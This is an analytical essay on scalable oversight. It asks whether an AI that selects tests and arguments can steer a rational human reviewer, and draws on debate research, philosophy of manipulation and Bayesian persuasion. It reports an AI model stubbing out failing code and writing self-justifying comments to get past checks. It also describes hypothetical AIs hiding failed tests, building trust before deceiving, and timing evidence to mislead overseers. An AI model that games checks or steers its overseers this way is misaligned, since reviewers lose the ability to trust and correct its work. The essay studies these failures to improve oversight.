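# Whether a rational overseer can be steered to conclusions they would reject on reflection

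## What the question asks

People who use AI systems often have to judge work that they could not have done themselves and cannot check in full. AI safety researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of how a person can supervise a system that knows more, or works faster, than they do. Much of what the person learns comes from the system they are judging, which picks the evidence and writes the explanations. The question is whether someone who reasons well, by methods they approve of, can still be led to believe whatever the supplier of the evidence chooses.

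An engineer at a bank might have to decide whether an AI-written payment program is safe to release. The program is several hundred thousand lines long, far more than she can read. The AI gives her tests, all of which the program passes, and a written explanation of why the design cannot lose or misdirect money. She can ask for more of both, and the AI supplies them. When she makes her decision, everything she knows about the program comes from the AI.

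Engineers already make similar decisions. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Anthropic's model Claude to translate Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript, into another programming language in eleven days. (Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun.) The change added more than a million lines. He relied on an existing test suite with about a million individual checks, and on other copies of Claude that saw only the new code and were told to assume it was wrong. His position was better than the bank engineer's, because the AI had not picked the tests. Even so, when he asked it to get the code to compile, it replaced some of the failing functions with empty stand-ins and began attaching long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of defence, and the behaviour stopped within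 hours. The tests also missed some faults, since the old version of Bun had shipped with memory errors and crashes even though the team ran the suite on every change.

### The terms

The engineer at the bank is the *overseer*, the person or group who judges an AI system's claims or work and acts on that judgement. The AI is the *persuader*, the person or system that chooses the evidence and arguments the overseer sees. A persuader may be honest, and it may also mislead without intending to. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) points out that a system trained on human data might have no notion of truth apart from the answers that people call best.

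*Steering* is choosing what the overseer sees so that she reaches a conclusion picked in advance, whether or not it is true. If the AI shows the engineer only favourable tests, and would have done the same for a broken program, it is steering her even if the program works.

A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. *Bayesian updating* means changing credences in response to evidence by the rules of conditional probability. Suppose the engineer starts with a credence of 0.5 that the program is safe. She knows that a safe program always passes a certain test and that an unsafe one passes it half the time. The program passes. Her new credence is

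(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3.

A pass on a second, independent test of the same kind raises her credence to 0.8. Both figures assume that she would have heard about a failure. If the AI ran twenty such tests and reported only two that the program passed, an unsafe program would almost certainly have led to the same report, and her credence should hardly move from 0.5.

An *endorsed process* is a way of forming beliefs that the overseer approves of in advance as likely to improve her judgement. The engineer might endorse asking for a test of every function that handles money, reading the explanation twice and sleeping on the decision. *Reflection* is careful further thought with more time, information and counterarguments. She would reject her verdict on reflection if, for example, she would change her mind after a month of studying the source code with a colleague who argued against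 her. Irving and Askell describe the ideal limit of reflection as a person with all the world's knowledge, no biases and unlimited time to think, though they doubt that this idea is well defined for real people.

### Three claims that are easy to run together

Someone who says that a good process protects the overseer could mean three different things. The *narrowness claim* is that the process leads to a small range of conclusions no matter who does the persuading. The *correctness claim* is that those conclusions are true, or at least would survive reflection. The *competence claim* is that real people, not only idealised reasoners, reason well enough for the first two claims to hold.

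Without narrowness, the overseer's verdict is worth very little. If one choice of tests would lead the engineer to call a program safe and another would lead her to call the same program unsafe, her answer depends on what the persuader wanted.

But a process can be narrow and wrong. Imagine that the bank asks ten AI systems from ten companies to present the program to ten different engineers, and every engineer concludes that it is safe. All ten sets of tests sent payments through one at a time, because programmers usually write tests that way. The program loses money only when two payments reach the same account at the same instant. The engineers are all wrong, even though none of the AI systems lied to them. Hiring an eleventh engineer would help only if he had different habits.

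*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) reports a small experiment in which errors clustered in this way. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few visible pixels. Two programs took turns revealing pixels to it, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when the opponents chose the six and the false digit was fixed in advance. The remaining mistakes fell largely on two digits, because a 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect the rules were responsible. Players could reveal only pixels that belonged to the written stroke, so an honest player could not point to an empty spot where an 8 would have had ink. The judge was a small neural network, so the result is weak evidence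 of how often people would err. But the mechanism does not depend on the kind of judge, because in every game the rules excluded the one sort of evidence that would have exposed the lie.

Barstad states in *Alignment with argument networks and assessment predictions* that rules that force correct answers leave little room for contradictory ones, but the reverse need not hold. A contradiction test checks whether a persuader can win acceptance for both a claim and its denial under the same rules. It therefore measures how little room the rules leave for contradictory answers and gives only indirect evidence of correctness, so the ten engineers might well pass it.

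Even the step from correctness to narrowness requires a question with a single right answer. Whether the program loses money has one, but whether the bank should replace its staff with the program may not. Irving and Askell expect people and cultures to keep disagreeing about some questions of value however much they reflect. On such questions, two overseers could reach opposite conclusions and each still accept their own on reflection.

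The competence claim is about psychology, so no theorem about ideal reasoners can establish it. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion instead of by its logic. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds a difficulty specific to this kind of work. Even highly trained evaluators may start out assuming that the system is extremely competent, since otherwise nobody would be paying them to evaluate it. An evaluator who thinks the system knows more than she does is more likely to defer to it when she should not.

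A larger panel of judges does not settle the question either, because majority voting improves accuracy only when each judge is more likely to be right than wrong. If each of eleven people independently has a 60% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, their majority is right about 75% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only about 25% of the time. Irving and Askell mention this limit.

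### Why alignment research needs an answer

AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what people want. For many tasks nobody can write down a rule that scores the result, so researchers rely on human judgement instead. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives economic policy and the security of a large computer network as tasks where one person cannot understand the situation well enough to judge what the system did. Three well-known families of methods try to get a usable judgement anyway, and in each the system does well by convincing somebody.

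The simplest case is training on human approval, in which people rate a system's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more common. Christiano and colleagues warn that a system that maximises reported satisfaction may keep up false appearances or manipulate its users into giving high ratings.

In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the AI answer those, and the person combines the answers into a reply. The AI then learns to give that reply directly. The original version trains the AI by imitation and doesn't reward persuasion, but answers are still judged only by whether the person accepts them and passes them on.

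In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and the system that convinces the judge wins. Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate, observe that it and amplification depend on people in similar ways. Both work if lying is harder than countering a lie, whether by refuting it, as in debate, or by asking the question that would expose it, as in amplification.

If an overseer can be led to almost any conclusion, all of these methods train systems to lead her. If a well-designed process leads her only to true conclusions, training systems to convince her also trains them to be right. If the process leads her to a narrow range of conclusions that are wrong, training will make the systems' errors consistent, which may make them harder to notice than contradictory answers would be.

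### An objection, and the hope on the other side

Charlie Steiner, who writes on AI alignment, objected in December 2022 that approval training, amplification and debate all favour the claims people find most convincing and palatable over those that are true. He says this matters mainly because people make systematic mistakes and find certain lies more compelling than the truth. He cites recent politics as evidence and cautions readers against assuming that the lesson applies only to their opponents. He concludes that a proposal that depends on humans converging on rational behaviour does not solve alignment.

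The objection to the competence claim is that even if an ideal overseer were perfectly safe, this would help no one. On a softer view, people would notice such failures and fix them over time, as they have with other technologies. That may be true of visible failures, such as missing money, but it is much less reassuring when the failure is a false belief that the overseer has no reason to revisit.

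The force of the objection depends on how much rationality a method requires. If people must weigh a whole case soundly, Steiner's point is hard to answer. The opposing hope is that a method can require much less. Irving and Askell argue that a sufficiently strong judge could follow arguments they could never have come up with, checking the arguments for consistency with each other and with known facts. Irving and colleagues give the example of a proof thousands of pages long in a branch of mathematics that the judge has never studied. Two AI systems disagree about where the first mistake lies, and they narrow the dispute to one small inference. The judge can see whether its last line follows from the lines before, even without knowing what the terms mean. Barstad goes further and would have people review each piece of an argument in isolation, preferably without knowing what the whole argument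 is about, so that their wishes about the conclusion cannot influence their judgment.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when this hope is justified. They use the computer science idea of an interactive proof, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover, and they allow for a human verifier who makes mistakes. In one example, a conference organiser checks an AI's claim that a schedule contains no conflicts. If the schedule must meet *J* requirements and the organiser checks one at random, a faulty schedule fails the check with probability at least 1/*J*, whatever the AI does. The random choice prevents the persuader from selecting the evidence.

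Random checking is less reliable than it first looks. If a schedule breaks 50 of 1,000 requirements, 59 random checks will expose a fault about 95% of the time. If it breaks only one, the organiser has to check 950 requirements to be equally sure. The organiser's mistakes also matter because, under Zhang and colleagues' rules, a single failed check means the schedule is rejected. An organiser who carries out each check correctly 99 times in 100 is guaranteed only about a 55% chance of getting a flawless schedule through 59 checks.

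Their guarantees also apply only to claims with a definite truth value, and only where somebody can say in advance how often a check would pass a false claim. A conference schedule meets both conditions, but "this program is safe" does not, at least until the engineer has turned it into a list of requirements, and her list may miss the fault that matters. Zhang and colleagues used AI models as the verifier in their simulations, so they offer no new evidence on whether people can judge single steps reliably. They cite experiments from 2020 by William Saunders and others in which each judge saw one step of an argument. The judges could flag some of the invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

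Irving and Askell suspected that debate would remove a judge's biases and improve their reasoning if the judge's ability were above some threshold, and would amplify the biases if it were below. They did not know whether people are above it. They called the threshold only an intuition, and allowed that it could vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall below it on many of them.

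## The difference between rational persuasion and manipulation

A rule against manipulation is one possible protection for an overseer. It would let the AI give the bank engineer reasons to release the program, but not trick her, frighten her or influence her in ways she does not notice. Whether the rule would stop an AI from steering her depends on what manipulation is, and philosophers have not agreed on a definition. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) surveys their attempts. Most writers place manipulation somewhere between coercion and rational persuasion, but that range is wide and includes guilt trips, charm, nagging and exaggeration.

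Two versions of the engineer's case help distinguish the accounts. In the *hidden-failures* version, the AI runs twenty tests and the program fails three. The AI reports the seventeen passes and leaves out the three failures. The engineer reasonably expects a full report, so she approves the program, and it loses money. Everything the AI told her was true, and she reasoned correctly from it.

In the *clean-record* version, the program is safe and passes all twenty tests, and the AI reports all twenty results. It would have withheld any failures, but there were none. The AI is steering the overseer here too, because it would have argued for release whatever the results were.

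### Influence that goes around reason

*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes the dominant view as being that manipulation bypasses or subverts a person's rational capacities. Gorin means the capacities to revise beliefs logically, weigh options against one's own values, take in new information and act on the result. The clearest examples of bypassing are imaginary. In one, which Gorin takes from the philosopher Alfred Mele, a dean has psychologists brainwash a professor named Beth into working harder, and her own reasoning plays no part in the change.

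Taken literally, this view covers almost nothing that people ordinarily call manipulation. Gorin gives the example of Jones, a religious sceptic running for president, who quotes Scripture to win over conservative believers. They vote for him because they infer that he is like them, and his trick would not work if they couldn't draw that inference.

A defender can argue that manipulation "subverts" people's reasoning. Officials who frighten the public before pushing through a security bill do seem to do this, because fear makes people give too much weight to safety. But Gorin also describes a doctor who wants a very ill patient to turn down a treatment. He tells her, truthfully, that 10% of patients do not survive it, and avoids the equally true statement that 90% do. He uses a weakness already present in her reasoning, without stirring up anything that stops her from thinking.

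Perhaps subverting reason means preventing it, in any way, from serving its function. If that function is to advance a person's own goals and values, Gorin has a counterexample. Jacques believes that life would be worthless if God did not exist. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, gives him the strongest arguments for atheism, and Jacques kills himself. James did nothing to stop Jacques from thinking clearly by his own standards. One can reply that reason has the broader function of responding to whatever good reasons there are, and that Jacques had no good reason to die.

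Gorin's answer to that reply matters most for an overseer. The philosopher Claudia Mills wrote that a manipulator treats reasons as levers, and that a bad reason can work as well as a good one. Gorin points out that someone who cares only about whether a reason works will also use a good one whenever it works better. Suppose I plan to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To earn your trust, I spend those months giving you sensible advice, sound arguments and claims you can easily check. Then I have to leave the country, and I never tell the lie. Gorin says I was manipulating you the whole time, even though you reasoned without error.

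Gorin's other case is a candidate who cares only about global warming. She adopts whatever other policies are popular, argues for them well and wins. Gorin allows us to suppose that those policies were the right ones. The voters acted on good reasons, but he still thinks she manipulated them.

A critic could object that both audiences do end up with a false belief about the speaker's motives, so the cases would be ordinary deception about an unusual subject. That may be right, but the engineer still has a problem, because sound arguments produced the false belief. For example, an AI could report honestly on a thousand small programs so that the bank stops checking before the large one arrives, and the bank would find nothing to object to in any single report.

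### Trickery, hiding and indifference

Other accounts start from what happens to the target's state of mind. Noggle (1996) argues in *Manipulative Actions* that a manipulator can work on a person's beliefs, desires or emotions, each of which has its own ideals. Beliefs should be true and attention should go to what is relevant, desires should follow what the person thinks she has most reason to do, and emotions should suit the situation. To manipulate someone is to try to move her away from these ideals. His example is Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello*, who convinces Othello that his wife is unfaithful largely through insinuation and a misplaced handkerchief.

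Noggle adds in a footnote that deliberately omitting relevant information also counts as manipulation, as when a charity collector does not mention how much of the money goes to salaries. On this account, the hidden-failures version is manipulation even though every statement in the report was true. Flooding a person with irrelevant facts until she cannot concentrate on the relevant ones is also manipulation, and it would not be hard to do this to someone reviewing several hundred thousand lines of code.

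Trickery does not explain all manipulation, though. A teenager who nags for a new phone is not fooling anyone, so some philosophers treat manipulation, or at least one kind of it, as pressure that falls short of coercion. An AI that resubmitted its request for release every ten minutes until the engineer gave in would be using this kind of pressure. In 2025 Noggle proposed that trickery and pressure both work by inducing a mistake, since a person who yields to pressure acts against her better judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry leaves open whether this proposal will convince people.

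Accounts of manipulation also differ on whose ideals count. Noggle's 1996 account uses the manipulator's own, so a manipulator must be trying to lead someone into what he himself regards as error. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) calls this type of account influencer-centred. Other philosophers require the belief or emotion to actually be faulty. The choice matters a lot for AI because a system with no notion of truth beyond human approval, a possibility Irving and Askell raised, could leave out the three failures without regarding the engineer's resulting belief as faulty. On Noggle's account, it would not be manipulating her.

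Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who wrote *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* in response to public anger about what people were calling online manipulation, define manipulation as hidden influence. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they write that the target is not consciously aware of the influence and "couldn't easily become aware of" it. The definition fits the doctor's patient, who notices the number she hears but not how the wording affects her. It fits nagging and guilt trips less well, because they are hard to miss.

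On this account, whether the AI manipulates the engineer depends on what she knows about the selection. If she believes she has the full report, the omission is hidden from her. If she can read on the first page of the manual that the AI reports only passes, the influence is in the open, even though she still does not know about the three failures.

In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Michael Klenk (2022) argues that manipulators are negligent in how they choose their methods. They pick a method because it is effective in getting someone to believe or want something, not because it reveals reasons to that person. Klenk compares this to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's technical sense, which is speech that shows no care for the truth, whereas a liar sets out to communicate something false. Manipulation of this kind needs no ill will, so it is a good description of what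 training on human approval might produce, since a high rating counts the same whatever the reason for it.

Klenk also separates manipulating someone from being manipulated. He holds that a person's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it, and that a technology can cause such an injustice without having any intentions. The resulting belief may even be true. If Desdemona really had been unfaithful, Othello could still have complained about how Iago convinced him of it.

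Klenk's indifference account may count too much as manipulation. A person dresses up for a job interview because it works, even though one good suit is poor evidence of what someone is usually like. Hardly anyone would say that the applicant had manipulated the interviewer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example against the idea that all non-rational influence is manipulative, but it seems to be a problem for Klenk's account as well.

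Gorin's later definition of manipulation, from 2018, as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons" comes closest to steering. In both versions of the engineer's case, the AI would have argued for release whether or not the program was safe, so its argument does not track the reasons for releasing it. If the AI can act deliberately, this is manipulation even when the program works.

### True statements chosen for effect

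The persuaders discussed so far have been scheming or careless, but *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) considers a sincere one. Anna and Bob are discussing abortion. Anna is strongly pro-choice, and she knows some true facts about fetal development that Bob would probably count against her position. She thinks he would be wrong to do so, so she withholds the facts to avoid misleading him. Everything she does say is accurate and relevant, and she believes her conclusion.

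Breakey uses the term "rational manipulation" for cases where a persuader wants to convince someone of a claim she thinks true and justified, but deliberately withholds true information she knows because the other person might take it as important evidence against the claim. The other person must also have no compelling reason to expect her to withhold it. Breakey thinks rational manipulation is usually wrong, partly because it works only as long as the other person does not know about it, and so fails what he calls a "sunlight test".

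He does allow for limits of time and space. A speaker who leads with her best points and never gets to the rest has a good excuse, though a weaker one in a long discussion. Putting an awkward fact in the fine print in the hope that nobody reads it counts as suppression. An AI that explains a huge program to one person has to leave nearly everything out, so it is useful to ask why it omitted what it did.

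A sincere AI might hide the three failures because it is confident that the tests were badly set up. If it is right, the engineer reaches the correct verdict and no one loses any money. Her review has still achieved nothing, because the AI removed the only evidence that might have led her to disagree with it. She would have approved the program even if the AI had been wrong about the tests. The bank hired her to catch the AI's mistakes, and when the evidence is hidden, she is no more likely to catch a sincere mistake than a lie.

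The condition about expectations has the odd consequence that people are not rationally manipulated when they expect evidence to be withheld from them. Jurors know that the rules exclude some kinds of evidence, and customers know that a salesman will not volunteer a car's faults. An overseer who knows that an AI is arguing for one side is in the same position, as is a judge in a debate between two AI systems. This knowledge gives the overseer a reason to look elsewhere, but she still does not know what is missing. How far she should discount what she sees is a question about probability, which no definition of manipulation can answer.

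Choosing the audience can mislead people in a similar way. Thomas Mitchell, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that someone who chooses which arguments each person sees is liable to mislead them, even if he uses only rational persuasion. An AI might show one reviewer the security tests that she finds reassuring and another the speed tests that he cares about. Each would see only true results, and each might assume that the other had checked the rest.

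### Reasons that insult the listener

A persuader can also wrong someone without misleading her. George Tsai argues that giving a person reasons can be paternalistic, even though it leaves the decision to her, when the persuader acts out of distrust in her capacity to recognise or weigh the reasons that bear on her own good. Offering reasons can then insult her or intrude on her thinking.

Tsai, in *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships*, separates two complaints about paternalistic acts. One is that they reveal distrust of the other person, and the other is that they try to take over something that was that person's to control. In one of his examples, a man does not tell his flatmate that her abusive ex-boyfriend came to the door, because he worries that she will go back to her ex. Tsai thinks a close relationship can make such an act acceptable when it would be wrong between strangers.

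Philosophers who have replied to him disagree mostly about what makes persuasion wrong when it is wrong. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017) accepts his main claim but holds that objectionable persuasion is wrong because it goes against the person's will. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is ever paternalistic, it interferes with someone's inquiry for the sake of her own knowledge. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, instead treats offering people reasons on moral matters as an essential way of recognising them as rational agents. If that is true more generally, an AI that withheld its arguments for fear of influencing the engineer would not be treating her well either.

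Tsai's argument only partly applies to the engineer. The engineer asked for the AI's case, and her decision concerns the bank's customers more than her own good. The AI may also be right to distrust her abilities somewhat, since it knows the program far better than she does. And how respectfully the AI treats her doesn't show whether she will be right, since it could give her a complete and honest report condescendingly or politely hide the three failures.

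### Definitions for AI systems

Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities have tried to distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation for AI in particular. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as influence on belief or action that a person could in theory resist, and divides it into these two kinds. Both kinds of output are likely to shape, reinforce or change what users believe, prefer or do. Rationally persuasive outputs do this by providing "relevant facts, sound reasons, or other forms of trustworthy evidence". Manipulative outputs exploit cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresent information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. The paper treats deception as a special case of manipulation.

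These definitions describe outputs and their likely effects, so one can apply them without establishing what an AI intends. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite good evidence for exercise and shame the client about his body in the same conversation. El-Sayed and colleagues also expect AI to make the problem worse, because a system can adjust its approach to each reply, shift someone's view in small steps over a long exchange, and do so in far more conversations than people could review.

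They distinguish harm in the process of persuasion from harm in its outcome. Even rational persuasion can lead to a harmful outcome when someone lacks an important piece of information. In their example, a person is persuaded, without any manipulation, to give a child a nutritious meal, and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

The hidden-failures version does not clearly fit either definition. The AI supplied relevant facts and exploited no bias. It reported true results selectively, and the definition does not make clear whether that counts as misrepresenting information. This matters in practice because El-Sayed and colleagues suggest using language models to classify text as manipulative. A classifier given only the AI's messages might catch a false claim or an appeal to fear, but it could not detect three missing tests without the log of everything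 the AI had run.

Lawmakers have run into the same difficulty. El-Sayed and colleagues quote 2023 wording for a European Union ban on AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban would apply where the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Hiding the test failures certainly impairs an informed decision, but the philosophers disagree about whether it is manipulative.

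More recent work has not produced an agreed definition. In 2025, Cass Sunstein proposed a legal right not to be manipulated and applied it to AI, among other things. He doubts that anyone can define the everyday concept precisely, but thinks an approximate definition will do for the law. Shlomo Cohen argued in the same year that manipulation has no necessary and sufficient conditions, only a cluster of typical features, such as exploiting someone's psychological weaknesses and not being open about it.

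The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sets out several ways to treat AI systems that may lack intentions. One is to drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional. Another is to keep it and conclude that such systems never manipulate. According to the entry, many people will find these two options unappealing. The other options are to say that such systems manipulate only in a looser sense, to follow Klenk and look for a lack of concern with how the influence operates, or to trace the fault to designers who did not take enough care.

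### The engineer's case under each account

| Account | Hidden failures, unsafe program | Clean record, safe program |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Not manipulation, because she reasons about the tests | Not manipulation |
| Subverting reason | Unclear, because the AI withholds facts but leaves her reasoning alone | Not manipulation |
| Trickery | Manipulation, if the AI is trying to mislead her | Not manipulation, because the AI omits nothing |
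| Pressure | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
| Hidden influence | Manipulation, unless she could easily find out about the omission | Unclear, because the policy is hidden but changes nothing she sees |
| Indifference to revealing reasons | Manipulation, if the AI chose the tests only because they win approval | Manipulation, on the same condition |
| Failure to track reasons | Manipulation, if deliberate | Manipulation, if deliberate |
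| Rational manipulation | Manipulation, if the AI sincerely believes the program is safe | Not manipulation |
| Google DeepMind definitions | Rational persuasion, unless selective reporting misrepresents information | Rational persuasion |

Now suppose the engineer is perfectly rational. She draws every inference correctly, never tires, and is never swayed by the wording of a statistic. If manipulation has to bypass reason or interfere with it, then by definition no argument or report can manipulate her. The part of the DeepMind definition about exploiting biases cannot apply to her either, because she has none.

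She would still approve the unsafe program in the hidden-failures version. She had good grounds to expect a full report, and approval was reasonable given what she knew. Because she is rational, she won't mishandle the evidence she has, but she can't take into account the three results the AI withheld.

The definitions under which the overseer can be manipulated are no better for identifying when she is led into error. If indifference to reasons is enough to make persuasion manipulative, the AI also manipulates her in the clean-record version, where she reaches a true conclusion. Depending on how it defines manipulation, a rule against it could therefore forbid some persuasion that leads her to the truth and permit some that leads her to a falsehood. To find out whether an overseer is safe from steering, one has to ask whether the AI would have shown her the same things if its claim had been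 false, and what she can still conclude if she suspects that it would.

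## How far an ideal Bayesian can be led

An overseer who updates by Bayes' rule has to estimate how likely the AI would be to send each report if the program were safe and if it were unsafe. If she gets both estimates right, there are strict limits on how often anyone can lead her to a false belief, but a persuader can still have a surprising amount of influence over what she does.

### The average of her later credences

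The program passed the engineer's first test, which all safe programs and half of unsafe ones pass, so her credence that the program was safe rose from 0.5 to 2/3. A failure would have dropped it to 0. Before the test, she gave a pass a probability of 0.75, so her expected credence after it was 0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.5, equal to her starting credence.

This is no accident of the numbers. The *martingale property*, which philosophers call the Reflection principle, is that a Bayesian's present credence equals the average of the credences she expects to have later. To derive it, let *H* be the claim and let *E*₁, *E*₂ and so on be all the reports she might receive, including no report at all. Exactly one of them will arrive. After report *E*ₖ her credence will be P(*H* | *E*ₖ), so the average is

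Σ P(*E*ₖ) × P(*H* | *E*ₖ) = Σ P(*H* and *E*ₖ) = P(*H*).

If she could foresee that the AI's presentation would leave her more confident on average, she would have to be more confident already.

The property also limits how often she can expect a large change of mind. Suppose her credence in some claim is 0.1, and the AI may argue for it without a time limit. Let *q* be the chance that her credence ever reaches 0.9, and suppose she stops listening as soon as it does. Her final credence must still average 0.1. Cases where it reaches 0.9 contribute at least 0.9 × *q* to that average, and the other cases contribute at least zero. So *q* is at most 0.1/0.9, or about 11%.

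Most of that 11% consists of cases where the claim is true. When she does reach 0.9, she expects to be wrong at most one time in ten, so she assigns a probability of at most 1/90 to reaching 0.9 on a false claim. Her prior probability that the claim is false is 9/10, so the chance that a false claim ever gets her to 0.9 is at most (1/90) ÷ (9/10), or 1 in 81.

All these chances come from the overseer's own model of the persuader. Suppose the engineer starts with a 0.1 probability that a program is safe, and the AI reports passes on a series of independent tests, each of which an unsafe program passes half the time. Seven passes raise her probability to 0.93. She thinks an unsafe program would produce that report only once in 128 attempts, which is well within the limit. But if the AI keeps testing an unsafe program and reports only the passes, it will have seven to report after about fourteen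 tests, so it can mislead her practically every time. She calculated correctly from her model, but the model wrongly assumed that the AI would report every result.

A persuader who shows all the evidence but chooses when to stop collecting it is much less dangerous. In a discussion among statisticians, P. Armitage worried that someone could keep collecting data until a Bayesian was convinced of a falsehood. Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1962), compared that to building a perpetual-motion machine. In his example, an urn holds either three red balls and one black, or three black and one red. A persuader draws balls, putting each one back, and plans to stop only when the draws favour "mostly red" by more than ten to one, which takes three more reds than blacks. If the urn is mostly black, the probability that he never reaches that point, however long he draws, is 26/27.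 His chance of success is small because his audience sees every draw, including the black balls that count against him.

### Steering the verdict and leaving the average alone

Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) examines how much a persuader can gain when the listener is perfectly rational and knows exactly what the persuader is doing. In its main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge starts with a credence of 0.3 in guilt. She considers wrongful conviction and wrongful acquittal equally bad, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, and the law requires him to report the full outcome.

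The judge always acquits if there is no investigation, and she convicts 30% of the time if the investigation settles the matter. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that, for every 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. When the judge sees an incriminating result, her credence in guilt is exactly 0.5 and she convicts, so she convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent. (If she acquitted in a tie, the prosecutor could make the investigation very slightly more accurate and do almost as well.)

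Her average credence is still 0.3, because 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. But she convicts whenever her credence in guilt reaches 0.5, so making her certain of guilt would help the prosecutor no more than bringing her to 0.5. He also loses nothing if she becomes certain that a defendant is innocent, since she would have acquitted that person anyway. He therefore designs the investigation to leave her credence at either 0.5 or 0. By the argument that gave 11% above, the chance of raising her credence from 0.3 to 0.5 is at most 0.3/0.5, or 60%, and his investigation reaches that limit.

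The trick works only if the decision changes abruptly at some level of credence. If the bank released a program to a share of its customers equal to the engineer's credence, no choice of tests could raise the expected share, because tests can't change her average credence. Most approvals are yes or no, though, and for those the overseer's best defence is to require a high credence. If the judge convicted only at a credence of 0.9 or more, the prosecutor could get convictions in at most a third of cases, and about 5% of innocent defendants would be convicted instead of 43%.

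The judge is no worse off for having listened. If she ignores the prosecutor and acquits everyone, she is right about 70 defendants in 100. If she follows the evidence, she is right about all 40 she acquits and half of the 60 she convicts, again 70 in total. She now convicts 30 innocent people instead of freeing 30 guilty ones, but by her own standards these mistakes are equally bad. The investigation contained useful information, but the prosecutor designed it so that she gained nothing from it.

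Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the results are the same if the prosecutor can keep findings to himself, provided that he cannot falsify them and the judge knows which investigation he ran. They also show that no other form of communication would give him a larger gain, so 60% is a ceiling for any prosecutor facing a judge who understands the situation.

Understanding the situation is a demanding condition. In the standard order of moves, described in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019), the listener sees how the persuader will generate the evidence before she sees the evidence. For example, employers who know from a school's published grading policy that half the class gets top marks will interpret a top mark accordingly. A finished AI system also has a fixed way of responding, but nobody can read its policy from its internal numbers the way an employer can read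 a grading policy.

*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) extends the example to many questions. A person wants to answer *n* yes-or-no questions correctly, and an AI that knows the answers wants her to say yes as often as possible. If the questions are independent, she does exactly as well as she would without the AI, because the AI can treat each question as the prosecutor treats each defendant.

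If the questions are related, she may learn something useful, because the AI may no longer be able to adjust her credence on each question separately. Yachbes and Tardos prove that her gain is at most the amount by which the AI falls short of its ideal result, and that the AI's best strategy never removes more than half of the mistakes she would have made alone. In the most favourable case they give, with six related questions, she gets about 26% more answers right. These gains are small given that the AI in their model knows every answer.

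### Why free evidence should not hurt

The judge's break-even result is the worst case of a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. He proved that someone who can look at free evidence before she decides should expect to do at least as well as if she decided at once, and better if some possible result would change her choice. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back through Leonard Savage's 1954 textbook and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

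The proof uses one inequality. For each possible report *k* and each action *a*, let *f*(*k*, *a*) be the part of the action's expected payoff that comes from the cases where report *k* arrives. Someone who decides now must pick one action for all the reports, and gets the largest available value of Σₖ *f*(*k*, *a*). Someone who waits can pick the best action for each report, and gets the sum of the largest values of *f*(*k*, *a*) for each *k*. This sum cannot be smaller, because the action that is best overall is still available after every report.

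Suppose the bank gains $1 million by releasing a safe program, loses $1.5 million by releasing an unsafe one, and gains nothing by holding it back. At a credence of 0.5, releasing has an expected loss of $250,000, so the engineer holds it back. Now suppose she can run the test that unsafe programs pass half the time. If the program passes, her credence rises to 2/3 and releasing has an expected gain of about $167,000. If it fails, she holds it back. She gives the program a 3/4 chance of passing, so the test is worth $125,000 to her.

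Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, spells out what Good's theorem takes for granted. Looking must not change what the decision maker is looking at, or the options she has afterwards. In an Abbott and Costello film, for example, Costello uses up a match by lighting it to check that it is dry. The decision maker must also be certain that she will update correctly and then choose the best action. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects a mindworm to make him update on the opposite of whatever he observes, so he would do better not to look. The theorem also depends on which decision theory is used. It fails in Richard Jeffrey's, where people judge an act partly by what it would be a sign of, because choosing to look can itself be a sign of something bad.

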